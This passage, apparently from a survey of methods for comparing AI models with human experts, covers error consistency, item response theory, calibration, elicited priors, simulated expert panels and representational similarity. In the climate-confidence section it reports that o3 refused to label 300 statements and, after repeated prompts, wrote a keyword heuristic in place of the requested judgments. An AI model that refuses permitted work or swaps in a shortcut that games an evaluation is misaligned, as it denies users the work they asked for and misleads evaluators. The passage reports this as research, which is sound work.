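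Error consistency requires an answer key from a source other than the experts, such as biopsies for a model that reads scans. It also treats all wrong answers alike, so if a patient has heart failure but the model answers pneumonia and the physician answers asthma, the two count as agreeing because both are wrong. Klein and colleagues describe a variant for language models that Goel and colleagues proposed in 2025. This variant applies kappa to the answers themselves and adjusts the chance term for each model's accuracy. It would count the two wrong diagnoses as a disagreement.

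### What shared errors reveal

Error consistency assumes that two systems that work in the same way should fail on the same items. Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list in different steps but always produce the same result. Systems can also share errors because some items are hard for everyone. If a lab mislabels a blood sample, the physician and the model may both misjudge that patient even if they have nothing else in common.

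A low kappa can come from different strategies or from noisy use of the same one. Careless slips push kappa down because they occur more or less at random. For example, a physician who reads the same charts twice, once while tired, won't make exactly the same mistakes both times. It therefore helps to know how consistent people are with one another, which sets the human ceiling for this measure.

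High error consistency is not always desirable, either. Suppose a physician and a model each get 80 of 100 charts right, and a colleague reviews every chart on which they disagree. If they share 12 errors, they disagree on 16 charts, and the colleague catches those 16 errors but misses the 12 shared ones. If they share no errors, they disagree on 40 charts and the colleague catches every error. The hospital therefore benefits more from a model whose mistakes differ from its physicians', although it has more charts to review.

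### Accuracy gaps and small samples

Error consistency only partly corrects for accuracy. Suppose a specialist is right on 95 of 100 charts and a model on 60. They can agree on at most 65 charts, which happens when the model is also wrong on all five charts the specialist gets wrong. They would agree on about 59 by chance, so kappa cannot exceed 0.15. A model can therefore have a low kappa with an expert just because it is much less or much more accurate. Klein and colleagues point out that people tend to have similar accuracies, so on that basis alone one can expect higher kappas between people than between people and models.

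Kappa also can't show whether a model's errors resemble an expert's if either of them answers every question correctly. If both do, expected agreement is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero, so kappa is undefined. If only one does, kappa is 0 however accurate the other is.

Small samples are a more common problem. In the trainees' exam, a kappa of 0.5 from 100 questions has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Simulations by Klein and colleagues show that the interval is still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. For real data, they recommend bootstrapping, which resamples the items many times, as the AltRA-Test does. The middle 95 percent of the resulting kappas form the interval.

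They advise using at least 1,000 items per system and choosing items on which accuracy is around 75 percent and no higher than 90. Kappa would be easiest to interpret if the people got exactly half of the items right, because it would then equal the share of copied results whatever the model's accuracy. Few expert panels will label 1,000 items, though; the panel in the pregnancy chatbot study scored 59 items.

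### Vision models compared with people

Most measurements of error consistency come from vision research, in which people and models name the object in a picture. The people are mostly not experts, though nearly all of them have had plenty of practice at recognising everyday objects, so the results are more useful for seeing how the measure behaves than for judging whether models share expert knowledge.

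In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared image-recognition networks with ten people. In one experiment, each picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Kappa was 0.33 between people, but 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system, also scored 0.07 with people, but 0.71 with ResNet-50. In all three experiments with altered pictures, the networks were more consistent with each other than the people were with each other.

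Part of the gap between people and networks came from their difference in accuracy. On silhouettes, people were right 75 percent of the time on average and the networks 54 percent, which limits kappa to at most 0.56. But that limit doesn't explain the values near zero that the researchers found on line drawings and on the pictures with mixed shapes and textures.

Klein and colleagues later computed intervals for a larger 2021 study that had compared 52 models with people on distorted photographs. The main finding, that people were more consistent with one another than with the models, held up. The ranking of the models was much less secure, because every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours.

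The best models have since matched people on one such task. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes that ten people had named for an earlier study. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, and four of these, led by Claude Opus 4.6, were also as consistent with the people as the people were with one another. The other 30 fell short, and their median consistency was 78 percent of the human figure.

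More accurate models were only somewhat more likely to make human-like errors. In 37 percent of model pairs, the more accurate model had the lower error consistency. SigLIP and CLIP both learned from pairs of images and captions. SigLIP was more accurate than the people but shared little of their error pattern, while CLIP was about as accurate as the people and nearly matched their consistency. Eighty pictures are far fewer than the recommended 1,000, so the order of individual models is uncertain, as is whether the top four are level with people or somewhat above or below.

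### Comparing which questions are hard

Error consistency compares two individuals at a time, whereas *Psychometric Alignment* (He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compares a group of people with a group of models by estimating how hard each question is for each group. The estimates come from item response theory, a family of statistical models that test designers use to separate test-takers' ability from the difficulty of the questions.

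In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, each person has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of getting it right. If their ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 percent, and if it is one unit lower, 27 percent. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of who got which questions right. He-Yueya and colleagues do this separately for people and for models, which gives two lists of difficulties. Psychometric alignment is the Pearson correlation between the two lists.

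The correlation doesn't depend on each group's overall ability. If three questions have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 for the people and −3, −2 and −1 for the models, the correlation is 1 even though every question is easier for the models. This is an advantage over error consistency, which is limited when the two groups differ in accuracy.

One study used pupils' answers to maths questions to show why comparing total scores isn't enough. For each pupil, the researchers shuffled the right and wrong answers among the questions. Every pupil kept the same score, but the correlation between the questions' difficulties before and after the shuffle was only 0.07.

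They then tested models on three sets of human data: maths answers from pupils mostly aged 11 or 12, parents' reports of which words their toddlers could say, and the results of English speakers learning Spanish on Duolingo. For the maths questions, they first pooled 150 sets of answers from ten open models, but the resulting estimates of question difficulty did not match the pupils' well. On all three datasets, they also had individual models answer repeatedly while playing different people whose details came from the data, such as an 11-year-old girl eligible for free school meals.

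Playing these roles helped the models, but they still agreed with people much less than two groups of people agreed with each other. For the toddlers' words, the correlation was 0.97 between two groups of children and at best 0.61 between the children and a model. For Spanish, the figures were 0.74 and 0.43. In maths, two groups of pupils had a correlation of 0.93, and no model reached 0.6. These correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because in one simulation the correlation averaged 0.37 even after researchers altered the difficulty of all 50 questions for one group. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched or beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on all three datasets.

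The researchers also trained models on records of how real people had answered other questions. For the toddlers' words, this worked better than role-play, and the best trained model did about as well as data from 10 to 20 real children would have. On the other two datasets, training did no better than the best role-play.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Athreya and Malladi describe another use of the approach, the CHART-6 benchmark, which correlates how difficult items are for models with how difficult they are for people on six tests of chart reading. The standard for comparison is the correlation between two halves of the human sample.

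Pupils, toddlers and language learners are not experts, and the 2024 study was meant to simulate learners, but the same method would work with physicians. If a model did badly on routine cases and well on rare ones, the difficulty of each case for the model would correlate poorly with its difficulty for physicians, even if their total scores were the same.

If a model answers every question correctly, its answers can't be used to estimate which questions are harder. Similarly, GPT-3.5's answers to one prompt about the toddlers' words varied too little for the researchers to fit the Rasch model. It is also doubtful that 150 sets of answers from one model make up a population. Physicians differ because they trained in different places and have seen different patients, whereas the sets of answers differ only because of the role in the prompt and the randomness in text generation.

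### Models that agree with one another more than with experts

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, compared models with human experts at judging how well a teacher teaches. Their data came from a study of about 350 fourth- and fifth-grade maths teachers in four US school districts. Experts had watched videos of the lessons and rated them with two established scoring guides. The first covers maths teaching, including how well the teacher deals with pupils' errors. Its 63 raters were specialists in maths instruction who had to be certified and have their scoring checked regularly. The second, which had 19 raters, covers general aspects of teaching, such as how the teacher manages behaviour.

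Hardy and Kim had 16 language models rate seven aspects of teaching from transcripts of lesson segments, using three different prompts. They then measured how closely the ratings were related using distance correlation. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this statistic also detects relationships that don't follow a straight line, and its true value is zero only if two sets of ratings are unrelated.

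The models' ratings were much more closely related to one another than to the experts' ratings. The models also tended more than the experts to give a lesson high marks for every aspect if they gave it a high mark for one. Hardy and Kim conclude that the models share a general impression of good teaching that is only loosely connected to what the experts learned to look for. They suggest that this comes from training on similar internet text, which contains almost no real classroom talk because laws protect children's privacy. That is plausible, but they had no models trained on classroom talk for comparison.

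Some of the result has simpler explanations. The experts watched videos, while the models all worked from the same transcripts, which leave out tone of voice and what the pupils were doing. These omissions matter especially for ratings of behaviour management. The researchers included smaller models from earlier research to check that the task was possible from transcripts alone, but this doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from the missing video. The experts' ratings are also noisy, which lowers their correlation with the models' ratings but doesn't affect the correlations between models.

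### Whether the ratings predict learning

A model's agreement with experts matters to a school that wants better teaching only if the experts can recognise teaching that helps pupils learn. Hardy and Kim can check this because the data include a value-added measure for each teacher. It estimates how much more or less a teacher's pupils learned in a year than expected from their earlier test scores and circumstances.

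For each pair of lessons, the researchers checked whether a set of ratings and the value-added measure put the two in the same order. They summarised the results with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, adjusted for ties. A tau of 1 means the orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Models whose ratings were closer to the experts' did not track pupils' learning any better, and many tracked it less well. When the researchers controlled for factors such as the school district, the make-up of the class and how typical the segment was of the teacher, the models' average tau with learning was −0.16, and it was negative for all seven aspects. Lessons that the models rated highly tended to come from teachers whose pupils learned slightly less than expected.

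The table gives the four aspects the main analysis focuses on. The experts' figures don't include the extra controls, so the two columns can be compared in sign but not in size.

| Aspect of teaching | Experts' tau with learning | Models' average tau with learning |
|---|---|---|
| Managing behaviour | 0.07 | −0.36 |
| Dialogue about the content | 0.02 | −0.14 |
| Precise mathematical language | 0.12 | −0.18 |
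| Dealing with pupils' errors | 0.02 | −0.23 |

These figures also show that the experts' ratings predict learning in the right direction, but only weakly. (An appendix gives slightly different values for the experts, from 0.03 to 0.14.) Hardy and Kim ran seven checks on whether this relationship was real. It held in all seven for three of the aspects, and in five for dealing with pupils' errors. Any model that reproduced the experts' ratings exactly would predict learning just as weakly.

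This doesn't show that the experts are poor judges of teaching. Each rating covers only 7.5 or 15 minutes of one lesson, while the value-added measure covers a whole year and is noisy. Hardy and Kim compare the task to predicting a baseball pitcher's season record from a few innings. Earlier research that combined more ratings per teacher and used a more lenient measure of correlation still found correlations of only 0.09 for the maths guide and 0.18 for the general one. Test scores also leave out some of what the guides cover, such as whether the classroom is warm and respectful, which a school may value for its own sake.

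A model's ratings can agree with the experts' ratings and still correlate negatively with learning, because two weak positive correlations don't guarantee that a third correlation will be positive. Suppose the model's ratings have a Pearson correlation of 0.3 with the experts' ratings, which in turn have a correlation of 0.1 with learning. The correlation between the model's ratings and learning could then be anything from −0.92 to 0.98. High agreement with experts is good evidence about an outcome only when the experts predict that outcome well.

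Combining several models, a common way to reduce errors, often made the results worse here. Hardy and Kim first gave more weight to models that had done well on a test of knowledge about teaching. For dealing with pupils' errors, the typical tau with learning fell from about −0.15 for single models to −0.28 for the weighted groups. In a second version, they kept only the lessons on which three models gave the same rating, and for managing behaviour tau fell below −0.2. Averaging cancels out only the errors that models make independently, so the errors they share remain. Agreement among three models about a lesson is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts.

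Versions of the models that reason before answering did no better than versions that don't. The models tested include GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have since replaced, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to current models.

Hardy and Kim also broke down the models' errors by source, defining error as the squared difference between each rating and the value-added measure. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15 percent of the variation, so they doubt that switching models or rewording prompts would solve the problem. The largest parts, 19, 14 and 24 percent, came from how particular models or prompts handled particular transcripts, though the 24 percent also includes noise. This supports their practical advice, since nobody can tell in advance which model will do well on which lesson.

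The breakdown gives less support to their claim that common training accounts for much of the misalignment. Only about 14 percent of the variation in error came from the lesson and the aspect, regardless of the model or prompt. In a second analysis that tracked whether each rating was too high or too low, the part that all the models shared on a given aspect of a given lesson rose from 4 to 12 percent. The models do share errors, but on these figures most of the variation in error has other sources.

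## Agreement in confidence and in the spread of opinion

Two systems can give the same answers and make the same mistakes but differ in confidence. In the sepsis case, the physician puts the patient's risk at 40 percent, while the model's estimate is 95 percent. Patient outcomes and the physician's estimate are different standards for judging the model's figure.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements turn out true. If a model gives 100 patients a 40 percent risk of sepsis and about 40 of them develop it, the model is calibrated at that level. Researchers can check this using only the model's estimates and the outcomes. To check whether the model shares experts' confidence, they compare its estimates with the experts' own, which doesn't require knowing the outcomes.

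Calibration and agreement with an expert's confidence are separate standards, and a model can meet either one without the other. Suppose 10 of the 100 patients on a ward develop sepsis. The physician gives 20 patients a 40 percent risk, and 8 of them develop it. The other 80 get a 2.5 percent risk, and 2 of them develop it. A model gives all 100 patients a 10 percent risk. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they differ by 30 points on the 20 patients who most need attention. A model that copied an overconfident physician's figures would agree with the physician on every patient and be just as badly calibrated.

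### When experts split 70 to 30

Experts also disagree with one another, and a model can match their most common answer without matching how they divide. Suppose 70 percent of specialists would give a patient antibiotics and 30 percent would wait, while a model puts all its probability on antibiotics. Total variation distance measures the gap between two sets of probabilities. It is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

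distance = ½ × (|0.7 − 1| + |0.3 − 0|) = 0.3

The distance runs from 0 to 1, and here it is the share of specialists who would have to change their answer for the panel to match the model. A model that put 0.6 on antibiotics and 0.4 on waiting would be 0.1 from the panel.

In this case, the wrong model scores higher on agreement in answers. A model that always recommends antibiotics agrees with a randomly chosen specialist 70 percent of the time. A model that reproduces the specialists' split, recommending antibiotics in 70 percent of its runs, agrees only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A developer who picks models by their agreement with individual experts will therefore tend to pick ones that leave out the minority view.

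A split among experts is also different from doubt. If ten specialists are each 70 percent sure that antibiotics are right, all ten will recommend them. If seven are certain that antibiotics are right and three are certain of the opposite, only 70 percent of the panel will recommend them, though no one has any doubt. A model's answer of "70 percent" could describe either panel, so researchers need to specify whether they are asking about the experts' confidence or the split between them.

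### Recovering the confidence of climate scientists

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, publishes reports on the state of climate research. The scientists who write them attach a confidence level to many of their statements, based on the evidence and on how far their peers agree. For *CLIMATEX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 sentences that ended with a confidence level in brackets, removed the level and asked language models to restore it. The scale has five levels, but "very low" hardly ever appears in the final reports. That leaves low, medium, high and very high, so a random guess is right 25 percent of the time.

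On the 300 test statements, GPT-4 was right 44.3 percent of the time, or 47.0 percent when the prompt included one example of each level. Three college-educated people with no expertise in climate science averaged about 36 percent.

The researchers also scored the levels from 0 to 3 to see which way the errors went. All three models tested rated low-confidence and medium-confidence statements too high on average. Cohere's Command-XL was overconfident overall, by 0.71 of a level when given no examples. GPT-4 without examples was only 0.04 too high overall, so it must have rated some of the more certain statements too low. Its average rating rose by 0.22 for each step up in the experts' labels, whereas a perfect model's would rise by 1. A model whose ratings vary this little with the experts' labels will seem overconfident about uncertain statements simply because it can't distinguish them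 from certain ones.

Some of the success may have come from memorization. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 separated the levels about twice as well on the report published before GPT-3.5's training data ended as on the two published afterwards. But the earlier report covers physical science, while the later two cover the effects of climate change and ways to limit it, so the difference could also come from the subject.

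### Longer reasoning and the climate test

In 2025 the same researchers repeated the test with models that write out their reasoning before they answer (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*). The best of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 48.7 percent. A far smaller model that the researchers had trained on the other 7,794 statements scored 53.7 percent.

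The researchers varied a setting in Gemini 2.5 Flash that limits how many tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning it can produce.

| Reasoning limit (tokens) | Accuracy on climate statements |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| 64 to 192 | up to 45.0% |
| 768 | 35.7% |
| 24,576 (the maximum) | 41.7% |

The model's overconfidence also rose, from 6 percent with no reasoning to 21 percent with a limit of 384 tokens. It rose again on a second test, in which models had to recover how the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified 1,053 substances and other exposures. On that test, overconfidence went from 16 to 36 percent, and accuracy fell from 66.9 to 62.4 percent once the model began to reason.

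Lacombe and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning consistently impairs calibration, but their accuracy figures don't fully support this. With 300 statements, each figure has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, so the early gain could be due to chance. The lowest accuracy is the worst result from the many limits they tried, and accuracy at the maximum limit was back where it started. The rise in overconfidence is better evidence because it occurred on both tests, but it comes from varying the setting on a single model, which Google has since replaced.

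Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose to 89.3 percent when it could search the web. The researchers take this to mean that models lack evidence more than reasoning ability. However, the IPCC reports are online, with the labels printed after these sentences, and the researchers do not rule out that the model found the labels by searching. If it did, the score shows only that the model can look up an answer.

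A model can also do fairly well on the test without knowing much about the climate. OpenAI's o3 refused to label all 300 statements directly. After repeated prompts, it wrote a short program that assigned levels based on words in the sentence, such as "high" for "very likely" and "medium" for "suggest". The program was right 40.7 percent of the time, better than the three non-experts and close to several of the language models.

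No climate scientists have taken the test in either study, so it is unknown how well human experts would score, and the researchers think even specialists might do poorly. Their kappas are also hard to compare with others because they set chance agreement at 25 percent regardless of how often each label occurs, while ordinary Cohen's kappa calculates it from the actual frequencies. Under their method, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a kappa of 0.32.

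Although the papers discuss calibration, the test compares models' answers with the experts' confidence and doesn't check whether the statements are true. It also doesn't show how confident the model itself is, since a model could predict the authors' labels correctly while assigning quite different probabilities to the statements.

### Priors from models and from experts

An elicited prior is a finer measure of confidence than a four-level scale. It is a probability distribution that a person or model states for an unknown quantity before seeing the data, and statisticians use it to learn more from small samples.

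A model can match an expert's best guess and still distort the analysis by being too sure of it. Suppose two experts both expect a drug to help 30 percent of patients, but one states the prior as Beta(30, 70) and the other as Beta(3, 7). A beta distribution's mean is the first number divided by the sum of the two, so both priors average 0.3. The sum is roughly how many patients' worth of evidence the prior counts for, which is 100 for the first expert and 10 for the second. If the drug then helps 5 of 10 patients in a trial, updating the prior adds 5 to each number. The first expert's estimate rises to 35/110, or 32 percent, and the second's to 8/20, or 40 percent.

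Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, compared priors from several language models with those of six psychology researchers, whom another team had interviewed about typical results in their specialisms. For effect sizes, most of the models' priors centred on 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations, and GPT-4's on about 0.5. Psychology textbooks give 0.2 as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one, so the models may have been repeating a convention. For the typical strength of correlations, the models' priors had little in common with the experts'. GPT-4's prior had a single peak in the middle of the range, while the other models' priors had most of their weight at the two ends. Telling a model to play an expert in a particular branch of psychology made no noticeable difference.

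This comparison is only qualitative, and the six psychologists disagreed among themselves, as did the models. A second experiment used 25 questions about proportions in fields such as healthcare and marketing. Priors from the Llama models were generally vague, and those from GPT models were more definite. Mistral 7B occasionally gave priors whose first parameter was 1,000 or more, which is equivalent to having already observed over a thousand cases. The confidence of a prior depended more on the model than on the question. This is a bad sign, because an expert's confidence should depend on how much people know about the subject.

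The researchers also tested priors against real weather records. They asked models for the typical December temperature and rainfall in 25 cities, then counted how many days of records a simple statistical model needed before it predicted better than the prior. In many cases it needed two, the minimum possible. Selby and colleagues call a prior well calibrated if it aligns with experts' priors or if researchers can verify it some other way. This definition combines two standards that their experiments test separately, agreement with experts in the psychology comparison and accuracy in the weather test.

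### The prior a model states and the one it uses

A stated prior is evidence of a language model's knowledge only if the model also relies on it. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) checked this for medical predictions in *AutoElicit*. They used linear models, which multiply each fact about a patient by a weight and add up the results. They asked a language model for its best guess at each weight and how uncertain that guess was, using 100 wordings of the task, and combined the answers into one prior.

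The stated priors were useful. In one task, the linear model had to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia using sensors in their homes. With a language model's priors, it reached its best accuracy after about 15 labelled examples, 220 days earlier in the study than with an uninformative prior. The data were private, so the language model can't have memorised them.

The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo made-up patients and told it to predict their outcomes as a linear model would, then used its predictions to work out which weights it had applied. For example, if GPT-3.5-turbo states a weight of 0.8 for blood pressure, its predictions should rise by 0.8 for each unit of blood pressure. If they rise by only 0.1, it is using a different weight from the one it stated.

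The stated and inferred priors differed on all five medical datasets. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (maximum difference), the gap ranged from 0.15 for thyroid disease to 0.39 for urinary tract infections. Capstick and colleagues offer two explanations. Either the stated prior poorly reflects the model's knowledge, or the model can't use that knowledge when it makes predictions. They favour the second explanation because the inferred weights were often close to zero, so the predictions depended little on the facts about the patient. The success of the stated priors also supports this explanation. Poor arithmetic could also produce a gap, but it is probably not the main cause, because the predictions closely followed a straight line on these datasets. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and newer ones may be more consistent.

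### Whether stated beliefs predict decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested newer models on a similar question. They gave each model 200 cases from each of four diagnostic tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. They asked the model for the probability that the patient had the condition and, in a separate conversation, asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

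If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has about whether a patient has a disease, then its decision should add nothing more. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 percent chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. It diagnoses the disease in 40 patients and rules it out in the other 60. If 18 of the 40 have the disease (45 percent) but only 12 of the 60 do (20 percent), the decisions contain information about the patients that the stated probability left out.

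Decisions carried extra information of this kind in all 16 combinations of model and task. To measure how much, the researchers predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. On average, adding the decision reduced the error by 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout and by 5 to 6 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5. The gap is therefore small for the stronger models, and for some of them it is hard to distinguish from zero on this measure. Part of the gap may also be noise, because a model's stated probability varies between runs. The decision works like a second reading of the same patient, so it can add information even if both come from the same underlying estimate.

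The researchers also tested whether decisions change in the right direction. As the stated probability of disease rises, the model should shift towards actions that make more sense for sick patients. This held clearly in 9 of the 16 combinations, was uncertain in 6 and failed in 1, Llama on fever. This check is needed because a model that gave random probabilities and decisions would pass the test about extra information.

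Neither test requires the researchers to know how bad the model treats a missed diagnosis as being. This helps to separate knowledge from values.

After Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the stated probabilities to fit the outcomes better, the decisions still contained information that the probabilities lacked. It is also not enough for the probabilities to be consistent with one another. If a model puts a patient's risk at 30 percent, the risks it would give after each possible result of a further test should average 30 percent, weighted by how likely it considers each result. The models often broke this rule, including some that did well on the tests involving decisions.

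A model that passed both tests might still not hold the belief it states. Passing means only that its decisions look like those of someone who holds that belief, and a sufficiently capable model could misreport its beliefs and still pass. But failing is informative for a hospital that compares a model's stated risks with its physicians', because the stated risks could match while the model's decisions reflect something else.

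### Too little disagreement in simulated panels

Some researchers use language models to simulate whole groups of experts. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officers (CFOs) of particular companies on particular dates. The real CFOs had rated their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100 in a quarterly survey, giving 6,075 responses between 2002 and 2025. For each response, the researchers gave the model a profile of the company, access to web search and up to 12 of the same person's earlier answers. They told it not to use information from after the survey date.

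| | Real CFOs | Simulated CFOs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of quarterly means | 60.8 | 58.6 |
| Average standard deviation within a quarter | 16.5 | 12.3 |

The averages are close, but within each quarter the simulated CFOs disagreed with one another about 25 percent less than the real ones. The gap is much smaller when all 24 years are pooled, with standard deviations of 16.2 for the model and 17.6 for the CFOs, because the model's average varied more from quarter to quarter than the real average did.

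Even the 25 percent figure depends on the real answers the researchers supplied. The simulated spread was 90 percent of the real one for CFOs whose earlier answers were in the prompt, but only 26 percent for those answering for the first time. The model did more than repeat the earlier answers, since its scores still helped to predict a CFO's response after the researchers controlled for the previous one. But much of the disagreement in the simulated panel came from the real panel. The 26 percent figure is therefore the relevant one for simulating experts who have never been surveyed, because there are no earlier answers to put in the prompt.

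Graham and colleagues cite earlier findings that models trained on people's ratings tend to reproduce a group's most common view and lose the range of views within it. Statistics gives another reason to expect too little spread. Suppose a CFO is equally likely to answer 40 or 80. The guess that minimises the expected squared error is 60, so a model guessing this way would give the same answer for every such CFO, although their real answers differ by up to 40 points. For first-time respondents, the model's scores explained about 10 percent of the variation in the real answers. The best predictions with that accuracy would have about 32 percent of the real spread (the square root of 0.10), which is not far from 26 percent. The model may therefore have been making sensible guesses with little information, but a panel of such guesses is still a poor way to learn how much experts disagree.

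The study aims to predict what CFOs say, whether or not they are right. In the survey for the first quarter of 2020, just before the pandemic caused an economic downturn, neither the CFOs' answers nor the model's showed a drop in optimism. A pessimistic forecast from the model would have been more accurate but further from the CFOs' answers, and it would have suggested that the model was using information from after the survey.

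### A panel of six security experts

Simulated experts were also too uniform in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026). The researchers surveyed six professionals from security operations centres, which monitor an organisation's networks for attacks, about their use of AI. They then had six language models play the same six people, ten times each. The professionals often gave conflicting answers that reflected their different workplaces, whereas the models tended towards moderate answers and general best practice, even when the prompt described quite different people.

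This fits the CFO results, but the evidence is much weaker. The paper gives no single figure for the lost spread, and six people are too few to measure spread well. If a profession splits 70 to 30 on a question, six of its members chosen at random will all agree about 12 percent of the time. The researchers also reduced each simulated person's ten runs to the most common choice or the middle rating, which itself removes some variation. Several of the models were small or old, including a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters.

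Giarimpampa and colleagues also asked the models to reproduce the results of an earlier survey of 20 practitioners. How closely the models matched depended on the measure. They looked close to the practitioners under Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the overall shapes of two distributions. Most looked far off under chi-square divergence, which divides each squared difference by the practitioners' share.

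Suppose experts split 70, 29 and 1 percent among three options and a model splits 60, 30 and 10. The model scores about 0.97 on the researchers' Jensen-Shannon similarity and 0.55 on their chi-square similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. Almost all the chi-square penalty comes from the rare option, where the model's share is ten times the experts'. That difference matters if the rare option is a warning that only a few specialists would think to give. But in a survey of 20 people, one answer changes a share by 5 percentage points, so a large penalty may reflect who happened to respond.

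The researchers then compared the models with yearly surveys of security teams from 2017 to 2025, except 2020. The practitioners' answers changed over time, but the models' answers stayed much the same, even though the prompts named the year. The match was poor both for surveys from before the models' training data ended and for later ones. The researchers recommend using models to try out a questionnaire before sending it to practitioners, but not to replace the practitioners' answers.

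## Agreement in how concepts are organised

A physician and a model can give the same answers with the same confidence and still group illnesses differently. For example, a model that grouped illnesses by their effect on the pulse would put dehydration with sepsis and septic shock. This might not make its answers on familiar cases worse, but it would matter when the model had to judge which known illnesses a new one resembled.

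Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems treat the same items as similar or different. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, trace the idea back to John Locke, who considered whether anyone could find out that two people experience colours differently. Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers now study it under various names. Some measure how far two systems agree, some translate both systems' representations into a common space, and some train one system to be more like the other.

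### From similarity judgments to a correlation

Researchers compare how sepsis relates to other concepts in a physician's mind with how it relates to them in a model, because they can't directly compare the physician's idea of sepsis with the numbers the model computes for it. The comparison has three steps.

1. Collect similarity judgments. People rate pairs of items on a scale, or see three items at a time and pick the odd one out, as the teachers did for Nam and colleagues.
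2. Build a similarity matrix for each system, a grid with a row and a column for every item. With odd-one-out choices, the similarity of two items is how often people keep them together and reject the third. For a model, researchers usually take the list of numbers it computes for each item and measure the angle between the lists. The cosine of that angle is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
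3. Correlate the two matrices, counting each pair of items once.

The number of judgments needed grows quickly with the number of objects. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks and Human*, used THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 everyday objects. These make about 1.7 million pairs and over a billion triplets, so the collection's 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments cover less than half a percent of the triplets. To fill the gaps, the researchers gave each object a list of non-negative numbers and adjusted the lists to predict people's choices as well as possible. They then calculated the similarity of two objects by multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two lists and adding up the results.

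Suppose a physician and two models rate the similarity of six conditions from 0 to 1.

| Pair | Physician | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis and septic shock | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Sepsis and urinary tract infection | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Septic shock and urinary tract infection | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Heart attack and angina | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Heart attack and heart failure | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
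| Angina and heart failure | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Any infection and any heart condition (nine pairs) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Correlation with the physician** | | **0.94** | **0.78** |

Model A separates infections from heart conditions and makes no distinctions within either group. Model B gets the distinctions within the groups backwards, placing septic shock closer to a urinary tract infection than to sepsis. Model B still has a correlation of 0.78, because the correlation depends more on the differences between the two groups than on the differences within them.

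A model can also answer correctly without organising concepts as people do. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that were better at recognising objects often matched human judgements of similarity less closely.

### Coarse and fine agreement

To separate broad agreement from detailed agreement, Takahashi and colleagues removed the names of the objects on one side and tried to recover them from the similarities alone. If a model's matrix matches people's in detail, the object that people call a dog should be identifiable in the model's matrix by its distances from everything else. A program looks for the matching that minimises

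Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

Here D_ij is the distance between objects i and j for people, D′_kl is the distance between objects k and l for the model, and Γ_ik is how strongly the program matches the people's object i to the model's object k. The sum is small when the program matches objects that are close for people to objects that are close for the model. The researchers then counted how many objects the program matched to the same object in the model, and how many it at least matched to something in the same category, such as another animal or another tool.

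The comparison covered 27 image models. The correlations hardly differ between the main training methods, but the matching results do. The last two columns of the table show the best models of each type.

| Training | Typical correlation with people | Objects matched | Categories matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images alone | 0.4 | chance level | chance level (about 15%) |
| Images with category labels | 0.4 | about 10% | over 40% |
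| Images with captions (CLIP) | 0.5 | 20 to 26% | about 50% |

Chance level for single objects is about 0.05 percent, so even 10 percent is far above chance. Models trained on images alone still had some human-like categories. When the researchers clustered each model's objects, several of these models did about as well as those trained with labels.

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that language helps a model learn fine distinctions. Part of their evidence isolates the effect of labels fairly well, because some of the models learned from images alone and then received further training with labels on the same images, which raised their matching from chance to about 10 percent. But a category label contains very little language, and the improvement may have come just from the models learning from the labels which differences between pictures people care about.

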